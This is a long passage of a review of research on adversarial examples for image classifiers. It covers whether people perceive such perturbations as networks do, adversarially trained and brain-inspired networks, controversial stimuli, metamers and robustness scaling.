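| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
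| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 images would match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Among people guessing at random, 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so the method would count about 45% of them (26 + 18.5) as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

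*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) raised a related objection to the first experiment. A person choosing between two labels for each of 48 images scores above chance by matching the machine on 25, but needs 32 matches to rule out luck with the usual 95% confidence. By the stricter standard, the share of people who agreed with the machine falls from 98% to 81.2%.

Neither correction eliminates the effect. Agreement of 10% is nearly five times what guessing would produce, and 81.2% is still a large majority. It is harder to determine what people were agreeing with.

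### What the answer options give away

A person might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob only because bagels are golden. Zhou and Firestone anticipated this, so they had people choose between the network's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". But the network is typically over 99% confident in its first choice, so Dujmović and colleagues doubted that its second choice would be the hardest alternative for a person to reject.

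They chose the alternative labels by hand instead of at random. In one image, a fluorescent orange curve leads the network to answer "volcano". People had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which could contain such a curve. Across ten images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A separate group saw the same images with randomly chosen alternatives and agreed 49.8% of the time.

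The choice of images mattered just as much. The algorithm had produced five fooling images for each category, and the network was equally confident about all of them. Dujmović and colleagues had one group of people pick the most and least convincing image in each category, then tested other people on those images. These people agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing. The researchers also generated static-like images, which people matched to the network's labels no better than chance.

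Another experiment used images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, on the theory that people might also use a feature shared by so many networks. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the competing labels were hand-picked.

Hand-picked rival labels make the test harder. Agreement below chance means that people thought some of the rivals fitted the image better than the network's label did, so it doesn't show that they saw nothing relevant. Their scores with random rivals show that they did see something relevant, but it fitted several categories, while the network was nearly certain of one.

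Zhou and Firestone's own interpretation is similar. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, whereas a network has to pick a label and cannot express the difference. The two teams disagree more about the images that people cannot decipher. Zhou and Firestone suggest that some perturbations are too faint for the eye, which would make the failure one of performance rather than competence. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produces both decipherable and indecipherable images, and that other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people see but disregard. The reply is convincing for fooling images, which are plainly visible, but it leaves open whether people respond to faint changes in ordinary photographs.

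### Two copies of one photograph

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), including several members of the 2018 group, tested faint perturbations with no time limit. Given unlimited time, people normally name the real object in a photograph, so the team showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Both copies show the same omelette, so someone unaffected by the perturbations would choose each copy half the time.

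Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together, using perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. The smallest was half the usual budget for ImageNet. At each step of the attack, they rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at random so that the perturbation would work across different screens and viewing distances. The three main experiments had about 390 participants each, and every participant judged 96 pairs.

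One experiment used two altered copies of the same photograph, for example of a cat. One copy was altered to make the networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other to make them less likely to. However, a perturbation could make the cat look more or less cat-like just by sharpening or blurring it.

The next experiment compared a photograph perturbed towards "cat" with a copy carrying the mirror image of the same perturbation. Both images contained the same amount of noise, but only in the first was the noise aligned with the picture. The aligned images looked more distorted, although a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

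The last of the three dealt with distortion directly. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others, so a person who always picked the more distorted copy would be right on one question and wrong on the other. The weakness is that the question is odd, since neither copy of the omelette looks like a truck.

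In all three experiments, people chose the copy the networks favoured more often than chance. Averaged over the four budgets, the bias was between 3 and 5 percentage points in the first experiment and between 5 and 7 in the other two, and it grew with the budget. At the smallest budget, 2/255, people in the cat-or-truck experiment chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, puts the bias at this budget at 2 to 3 points. For the average over all four budgets to reach about 6 points, the bias at the three larger ones must have averaged around 7.

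A network that was not used to create the attack chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time at 2/255, compared with 52% for people. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were coin tosses, it determined about 71% of the network's choices and 4% of people's.

The study also revised two findings from 2018. Adding the artificial retina did not reliably increase the bias, so it was not essential. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-or-dog task with the large 32/255 perturbations and no time limit, people made mistakes on 13.5% of the upright versions and 8.9% of the flipped ones. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from perturbations that hid important parts of the animal, which people could not see even by looking longer.

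### How much a two-point bias shows

Despite this bias, people still saw an omelette, and they made few mistakes when they had to name a single altered picture, even at 16/255. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

Forced choice makes such a weak effect measurable. If Veerabadran's participants had been given a "Cannot tell" button, many might have pressed it, and the bias in their guesses would have gone unrecorded. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an experiment with such a button, which is the better design for finding out what people recognise because it separates real recognition from lucky guesses.

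The bias shows that some of the information that sways networks also influences people. The mirrored perturbations rule out the amount of noise as the explanation, and the cat-or-truck experiment rules out a general preference for one copy. Veerabadran and colleagues also found no sign in that experiment that a few unusual pictures caused the bias. But networks were poor at predicting which pictures would sway people most. Across pictures, the correlation between people's bias and an unseen network's bias was only 0.13 to 0.29.

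People may be responding partly to edges. In another experiment at 16/255, people compared images perturbed using transformers with images perturbed using convolutional networks, and judged the transformer versions to be more like the target category about 61% of the time. The transformer perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to choose the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

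### Features inside the noise

A perturbation made with a single network usually looks like noise, even when magnified. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that it contains fragments of recognisable features, hidden by noise specific to that network. If so, averaging perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the fragments.

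In one study, researchers took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 categories and computed perturbations designed to fool 270 neural networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. They averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, amplified the result and showed it to people without the photograph. People named the original object 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

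People recognised a kind of negative of the object. These attacks were designed only to make the network give a wrong answer, and they did so partly by reducing the contrast of the features that identify the object. Attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer could add features instead. A Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and clearer stripes, and a hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest.

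Menn and colleagues also checked that the recognisable part of the perturbation is responsible for the drop in accuracy. Four test networks averaged 81.8% accuracy on the clean photographs. Perturbing only the area inside the object's outline reduced this to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while perturbing only the background reduced it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was larger. This comparison slightly favours their theory because it counts everything inside the outline, including any noise, as a recognisable feature.

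The averaging helps explain why Elsayed and colleagues needed ten networks. Attacking several at once favours the features they share, which people are more likely to share too. Averaging does not fully explain the 2023 bias, in which Veerabadran's participants were swayed towards "cat" by pictures of unrelated things. The added features were clearest between similar animals. Menn and colleagues note that for very different categories, such as a car and a snake, networks make the change in different ways and the features tend to cancel out.

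### People as a yardstick for models

Elsayed and Mozer propose using people's sensitivity to adversarial images to judge how closely a model's vision matches human vision. If a model's perturbations sway people strongly, the model probably relies on features that people can see. As a small example, the transformers had a somewhat higher shape bias than the convolutional networks (46.9% against 41.7%) and were more robust to noise. With only two groups of networks, this is weak evidence that people's sensitivity predicts robustness, and when Veerabadran and colleagues measured separately how much each group's images biased people's choices, the difference was not significant (52.5% against 51.5%). Larger effects would make the test more practical, and *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that images made with adversarially trained networks change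 human judgements far more.

Tests on people can also show where a robustness benchmark sets an impossible target. On CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, some of which no longer fit their labels, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that people would score about 90%. The best network in that study scored 74%, about 16 points below the human estimate. The estimate comes from a small study, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar problem. When attacks within the same budget fooled a network that combines several resolutions, they fairly often changed what people saw in the same way. A benchmark counts these as the network's failures, even though a person would give the same answer.

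### Influencing viewers unnoticed

Elsayed and colleagues raised the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues add that an effect too weak to matter for one viewer could still be reliable across a large population, and that software could produce such images automatically. Sohl-Dickstein sees the result as a reason to worry about AI-generated material designed to manipulate people.

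None of these experiments tested whether an altered photograph can change how much a voter trusts a politician. They measured judgements about objects and animals, and the 2018 perturbations were visible. In the 2023 experiments, people compared two copies of a photograph and had to answer a question about them. A voter scrolling past a single photograph does neither, and a two-point bias in a forced guess may have no effect on what the voter thinks of the politician.

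More recent work has found larger effects without hiding anything in the image. In *When Agents Steer Human Perception* (2026), AI models fitted to individual viewers selected ambiguous pictures of animals that the viewers were likely to disagree about. This succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 34.6% for pictures chosen at random. *Visual Persuasion* describes software that changes a picture's lighting, background or composition so that vision-language models choose it more often. People also chose the edited versions more often than the originals. These methods are probably more useful than faint noise for influencing viewers, since people can see such edits without realising they were made to persuade.

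## Networks trained to resist attacks, and whether they categorise as people do

The perturbations that shifted the choices of Veerabadran's participants by a few percentage points were made using ordinary networks. When a network has been adversarially trained, people can often see what an attack on it has added to the image. Several research groups have taken this as a sign that the training makes a network's vision more like a human's. The evidence for this is good for images close to ordinary photographs, but much weaker for images further from them.

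### Images that a network treats as the same

Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look identical. For example, a mixture of red and green light on a screen can look the same as pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

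To make a model metamer of a photograph of a dog, the researchers ran the photograph through a network and recorded the responses at one stage. They then ran an image of random noise through the network and measured how far its responses were from those to the dog. The gradient of this difference shows how to change each pixel of the noise image to make the difference smaller. They changed the pixels slightly, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeated the process until the two sets of responses were nearly identical. They kept the result only if the responses matched far more closely than those to two random photographs and the network gave both images the same label.

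Later stages receive only the output of the matched stage, so they match too. If the network discards only what people ignore when they recognise a dog, such as its position or the lighting, the metamer should still look like a dog to a person.

About 20 people per experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. People could recognise metamers made from the early stages of ten ordinary networks but did little better than chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels produced similar results. So did networks trained on stylised images, although that training raises shape bias.

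Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made the metamers more recognisable, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, people could not recognise all the metamers from late stages, and they were choosing from 16 options, which makes it easier to guess the category of a badly distorted picture.

Whether a network had adversarial training mattered more for how recognisable its metamers were than how robust it was to attack. Across 26 networks, those more robust to attack had more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Robustness to corruptions and to out-of-distribution images did not predict recognisability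 either.

A network can resist attacks and still fail a metamer test, because the two tests detect opposite failures. An attack succeeds when an image looks unchanged to people but the network classifies it differently, while a metamer test finds images that the network treats as unchanged but people don't recognise. A network that labelled every image "dog" would be perfectly robust on photographs of dogs, since no attack could change its answer, but hardly any of the images it labelled "dog" would look like dogs.

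Much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is peculiar to the network it was generated for. When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Other networks were better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks, which suggests that the training removes some of these peculiarities.

### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and showed people the resulting images. People saw each image for 200 ms and then chose from nine animal categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

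The main experiments allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30. An image consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them. Spread evenly, a perturbation at the limit changes each number by 30 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.077, which is roughly 20/255. This is small compared with the difference between two photographs, but about five times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Random noise of this size hardly affects what people report.

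Perturbations made with an ordinary network had little effect on people. When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the picture's original category. The results changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 ms, so hurried viewing does not explain them.

The attack could also steer people towards a chosen category. They picked the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, with the same limit on how much the image could change, had no such effect.

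These results are strong evidence that an adversarially trained network relies on features that people also use. They don't necessarily show that people were fooled, because "frog" may be a reasonable answer if an attack has added enough frog-like features to a picture of a dog.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second network of the same type, which had not guided the attack. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this network. Adversarial training had therefore closed most, but not all, of the gap in sensitivity to these perturbations.

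### Steering neurons in monkeys

Researchers have found a similar effect in the monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT). Attackers can't compute a gradient through a monkey's brain, just as they can't through a human's, so Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, used a network as a stand-in for the neurons. They fitted an adversarially trained network to recordings from 21 sites in a monkey's IT, attacked the network, and showed the monkey the resulting images. They then refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days, during which the attacks became more effective.

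Guo and colleagues compared neurons with a network's units by dividing the change in each response by how much that response normally varied between photographs. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The attack on the neurons relied on an imperfect stand-in for them, so a better attack could only make the neurons look more sensitive.

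The monkey may still recognise an object when an attack changes the activity of one site in its inferior temporal (IT) cortex, because recognition draws on many neurons and the attack need not affect the others. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), nearly invisible changes to a picture strongly raised the activity of one chosen IT site and had little effect on its neighbours. Across targets that combined several sites, the intended change was about two and a half times the unintended one. The network that guided the changes generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys' neurons showed.

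*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. Both predicted neurons' responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter photographs in graded steps that should raise or lower a neuron's response. With the adversarially trained network, the correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.855 in one monkey and 0.711 in another. With the ordinary network, it averaged 0.470 and 0.308. These averages come from only five recording sites per monkey, but *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes a wider comparison in which an adversarially trained transformer also controlled neurons well.

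Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a network can predict a neuron's response well and still fail to control it. Researchers predict the response by multiplying each of the network's features by a fitted weight and summing. Some features, especially those for fine detail, vary very little across natural photographs. If one such feature varies by only 0.01 and its weight is wrong by 10, the prediction is off by only 0.1, so the fitting procedure does little to correct the weight. But a program that generates images to control the neuron may change that feature by 1, which makes the predicted response 10 units too large. The resulting picture is full of fine patterns that have little effect on the neuron.

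Other recordings count against the idea that adversarial training makes a network more brain-like in general. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used 3,200 pictures of objects from eight classes, such as cars and planes. For each pair of classes, they found the weighted sum of an observer's internal responses that best separated the two. This sum gives each picture a score, such as how car-like rather than plane-like it is. They then measured how closely two observers' scores agreed.

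| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 ordinary networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and nine adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks resemble one another but did not bring them closer to the monkeys. This is compatible with the results of Prince and colleagues, whose two networks also did about equally well on unaltered photographs. The advantage of adversarial training appeared when the researchers made targeted changes to a photograph.

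### Pictures on which two networks disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image made so that two models give confident but different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in 2020 with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. When they compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. When both networks had adversarial training, people often could not recognise anything in the images. This shows a difference from human vision, but unrecognisable images provide little evidence about where people draw the line between a lion and a dog.

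In November 2026 Itay Reznik, Moshe Sipper, Raz Lapid and Tal Golan published a version that avoids this problem, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They tested four of the most robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all trained against attacks of up to 4/255. They made their images with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet that turns random numbers and a mixture of category labels into a picture. The search was limited to pictures BigGAN can make, so the results contained object-like forms.

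For each image, they chose two networks and gave each a different target category, A for the first and B for the second. They then searched for the input to BigGAN that would

minimise −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where x is the picture and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to their targets. If the first network is 90% sure of "lion" and the second is 80% sure of "race car", the total is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If the first is 99% sure but the second gives "race car" only 1%, the total is about 4.6. A low total therefore requires both networks to be confident.

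The search did not use gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. It ran for up to 500 steps, each time testing 22 inputs and drawing the next 22 from around those with the lowest totals. Four networks make six pairs, and eight categories give 56 ordered pairs of targets. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most controversial images for each combination of network pair and target pair, for a total of 1,008 images (6 × 56 × 3).

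Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two target categories with no time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each kind of observer matched a single person's choice.

| Observer | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on images made against them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
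| The same networks, on images made against the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further adversarially trained networks, all images | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other people, on images made against each of the four networks | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The ambiguity of the pictures does not explain the result in the first row, because even when all ten people agreed on an image, the four networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. On a measure that took confidence into account, people's judgements were weakly related to those of the two convolutional networks and not significantly related to those of the transformers.

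### Why the four networks averaged 50%

The design makes the four networks average 50%, so figures near 50% don't prove that the networks were guessing. The two networks disagree about every image, and people can give only two answers, so exactly one network matches each answer. The figures do average 50%: (51.3 + 50.8 + 49.3 + 48.6) ÷ 4 = 50.0.

The first row of the table cannot show how often a network disagrees with people on pictures in general. The same problem would arise if a hospital reviewed only the cases in which two doctors gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The doctors would average 50% correct on those cases even if both were excellent and rarely disagreed.

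The design could have revealed a network that matched people well. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences followed those of one of the four networks, with as much variation between people as in the real experiment. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices on images made against it. In the real data, no network came close to this, and none did significantly better than its opponent in any of the six pairs. So none of the four has its category boundaries where people do, and none is clearly closer than the others.

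The 17 further networks provide better evidence of a general gap, because nobody had made the images to fool them and the design did not fix their average. They agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. The networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a consistent alternative to human categories.

Even this gap may be larger than it would be on other unusual pictures, because attacks often transfer between networks and many of the 17 belong to the same families as the four that were attacked, although Reznik and colleagues excluded networks built directly on two of them. The study shows that a network can resist attacks without categorising as people do. Because it included no ordinary networks, it leaves open whether adversarial training moves a network closer to human categories. On the simpler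 images of 2020, people did side with the adversarially trained networks.

Another possible objection is that people have peculiarities too, but nobody can target them as precisely as a network's. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a step towards targeting them in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*. They collected judgements of ambiguous handwritten digits from 246 people and fitted a separate network to each person. They then used pairs of these networks to make digits that the two corresponding people should read differently, which worked better than a random baseline. People's boundaries evidently differ too, but the comparison with the 17 networks already allows for ordinary differences between people. The comparison does not show how well one person would agree with the rest on images made specifically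 to fool that person.

### Beyond the attack budget

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images within a small distance of its training photographs. It does not directly teach the network to classify images further away, and the controversial stimuli did not have to be close to any photograph. A network can therefore learn exactly what it was trained to do and still classify a strange-looking lion as a race car.

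Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied this wider space by collecting images that a network confidently assigns to one category. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% sure that it was looking at, for example, a cat. Then they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied:

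dimension = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances).

Each variance measures how much the images differ along one direction. If images vary equally along two directions and not at all along a third, the formula gives (1 + 1 + 0)² ÷ (1 + 1 + 0) = 2. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the highest possible dimension is 3,072. Real photographs of one category have a dimension of about 10. The images that an ordinary network classified as cats with high confidence had a dimension of about 3,060 and looked like noise.

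On this account, an ordinary network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space of images, so every picture of a dog lies close to it and a small change can move the picture into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had a dimension of about 250, and only a few categories, such as horses, dogs and deer, produced recognisable images.

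The method probably produces part of the correlation between dimension and weakness. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is easily fooled, the search stops early and the images stay close to random noise, which has a very high dimension. The dimension is therefore not an independent explanation of the network's weakness. Still, the unrecognisable images show that even the most robust networks confidently put images in categories where no person would put them.

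Making networks more robust in the usual way may not fix this. Among the 17 further networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, accuracy under attack did not predict agreement with people, much as it had failed to predict recognisable metamers. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which model what the images in each category look like, and cite Imagen's human-like mistakes as a reason for optimism. Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment weakens the argument from Imagen, and nobody has yet tested generative classifiers on controversial stimuli at the scale of ImageNet.

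### How robust the best networks are now

On CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255, the best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.07% in 2023 to 73.71% in 2024, and the best model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey reached 75.28%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the most robust network in the study by Reznik and colleagues was Swin-L. It correctly classified 62.3% of 1,000 sampled images under AutoAttack and 79.7% without an attack. Reznik and colleagues chose their additional networks from the leaderboard as of February 2025, so newer ones may do better.

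The 2024 record on CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked how far bigger models and more data could raise it. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

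loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. In other versions of the formula, B and E depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

Even with perfectly realistic images, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which together used a little over 10²² calculations, and it assumes that training methods stay the same.

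The human score of about 90% that matches this limit is an estimate based on three members of the research team. They classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, which gave an average human score of 90.46%. People would probably misclassify some of those too. The match is suggestive, but neither figure is precise enough to confirm the other.

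They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. This fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues. An attack may have to change features people can see in order to fool a network that relies on them. As networks become more robust, a benchmark that keeps the original labels may therefore count a growing number of reasonable answers as mistakes.

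Removing the invalid images raised the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap stayed at about 17 points, so bad labels do not explain it. The comparison still favours people, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than the three volunteers.

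## Networks built or trained to resemble the visual brain

People can recognize objects despite small changes to an image, without ever having trained against an attacker. If this is because of how the visual brain works, engineers might be able to copy the relevant part and avoid adversarial training. Researchers have tried copying the structure of the early visual cortex, training networks on recordings of brain activity, and sampling images as the eye does. Each approach has produced networks that seemed more robust, but the apparent gain depends heavily on which attacks the researchers used to test them.

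### A fixed model of the primary visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, found that among existing convolutional networks, those with a layer that better matched recordings from the primate primary visual cortex (V1) were also more robust to adversarial attacks. They therefore built VOneNet, which replaces the first layer of an ordinary network with a model of V1. The V1 model stays fixed while the rest of the network is trained.

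The model first passes the image through Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and angle. In its simplest form, a Gabor filter is a wave that fades with distance from the centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) ÷ 2σ²) · cos(2πfx).

Here x and y give the position in the filter, σ sets its size and f is its spatial frequency. Rotating the pattern gives filters for other angles. Dapello and colleagues sampled the sizes, frequencies and angles from the distributions that physiologists measured in real V1 neurons.

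Half of the model's 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only when a stripe is in the right place. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. A complex cell's output is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the outputs of two filters whose waves are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a stripe gives filter outputs of 3 and 4, the result is 5, and it stays 5 if the stripe moves slightly and the filter outputs become 5 and 0.

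Finally, the model adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in real neurons. Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNets outperformed the networks they were based on by 18% and the best existing defences by 3% on a benchmark that combined adversarial attacks with ordinary corruptions.

### Attacking a noisy network

Most of the gain in the combined score was in adversarial robustness, and the noise seemed to be the main source of that improvement. The only attack used was PGD, which randomness in a network can make less effective. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer pointed out that robustness to corruptions had improved only marginally and that accuracy on clean images had dropped substantially.

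The reviewer gave the V1 model's average response as 0.3. If the noise variance equals the response, the standard deviation of the noise is √0.3, or about 0.55, nearly twice the signal. An attacker can reduce the noise by computing the gradient several times and averaging. Dapello and colleagues had averaged ten samples, which cuts the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but the reviewer suspected that ten was too few.

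The team then tried up to 128 samples per step. At a budget of 1/255, this lowered the accuracy of their version of ResNet-50 from 29.1% to 26.0%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.8%. Taking too few samples therefore did not explain all of the gain. However, 1/255 is only a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet, and at the largest budgets they tried, a single sample per step reduced the accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10 at the usual 8/255, small networks with the same V1 model at the front kept only about 10% accuracy under PGD and attacks from AutoAttack, less than adversarially trained networks.

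Hoak and colleagues wanted to include seven VOne models in their comparison but had to drop them all because altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack from running on them. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the models' robustness. The original robustness claim still lacks the stronger test it needed, but the failed runs don't show that the models are weak.

Later work has separated the V1 filters from the noise. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the processing before signals reach the cortex and removes the noise from the V1 model. It tests the result on corruptions, which involve no attacker that could be misled, so an improvement is easier to believe but provides little evidence about adversarial robustness.

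### Training on recordings from monkeys

Copying V1 requires a good description of what V1 does. Neuroscientists have no comparably simple description of the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where object categories are easy to read out. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) instead recorded from IT while macaques viewed pictures, and trained a network to recognise objects and match the recordings at the same time.

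A network's units don't correspond one to one with neurons, so the training compared patterns of similarity. For example, IT might respond similarly to two dogs but very differently to a dog and a chair. A table of these similarities for every pair of pictures describes how IT organises them, and a similar table can be made for the network. A measure called centred kernel alignment scores the agreement between the two tables from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, and the training increased this score.

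Networks that became more IT-like also made more human-like choices and were more robust to PGD attacks. But these gains did not extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings. This seriously limits the method's use in engineering, because nobody can record a monkey's responses to everything a camera might see. An earlier team had already used recordings from mice in a similar way.

### Training on human brain scans

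Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, worked around the shortage of recordings by predicting brain responses to pictures. They used a public collection of functional MRI (fMRI) scans of people looking at natural scenes to train a predictor for each of seven regions, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO) further along the visual pathway. The predictors could then estimate each region's response to every picture in ImageNet.

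Seven copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, were each trained to name the object in a picture and to reproduce the predicted response of one brain region. If the brain builds up robustness in stages, the copies trained to match later regions should resist attacks better.

As predicted, the copies guided by V1 and V2 gained least under PGD, the one guided by V4 gained more, and the one guided by TO gained most. The order stayed the same under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, so this result has passed a stronger test than VOneNet did. The order also held, with smaller gains, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. It was the same when the researchers froze the networks and used their output to write captions.

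None of the four control networks became noticeably more robust, so neither the extra task nor brain-like noise can account for the improvement. One control had no brain guidance, and another learned from a predictor with random weights. The other two learned from properly trained predictors, but the responses were to different pictures from those the network was classifying.

Shao and colleagues did not include a control network trained on an equally rich target from outside the brain, such as another trained network's responses to the same pictures. The benefit might therefore come from learning to reproduce any detailed and sensible description of a picture. The differences between brain regions are some evidence against this explanation, but later regions also carry more information about object categories, as the later layers of a network do.

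Their main measure, accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images, also needs careful interpretation. A network that scores 70% on clean images and 35% under attack has a ratio of 50%. One that scores 50% and 30% has a better ratio, 60%, although it names fewer of the attacked images correctly.

Shao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gain. In the guided networks, the loss changed more gradually as the image changed, which makes them harder to attack. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, can make the loss similarly smooth. But networks trained with weight decay developed a weaker shape bias than those guided by later brain regions, so the brain data did more than smooth the loss.

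Another possible cause was spatial frequency. People may be robust because they rely on broad patterns, or on a narrow band of middle frequencies, while networks depend on fine detail that is easy to disrupt. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities. Networks guided by later brain regions came to rely more on low and middle frequencies and less on high ones.

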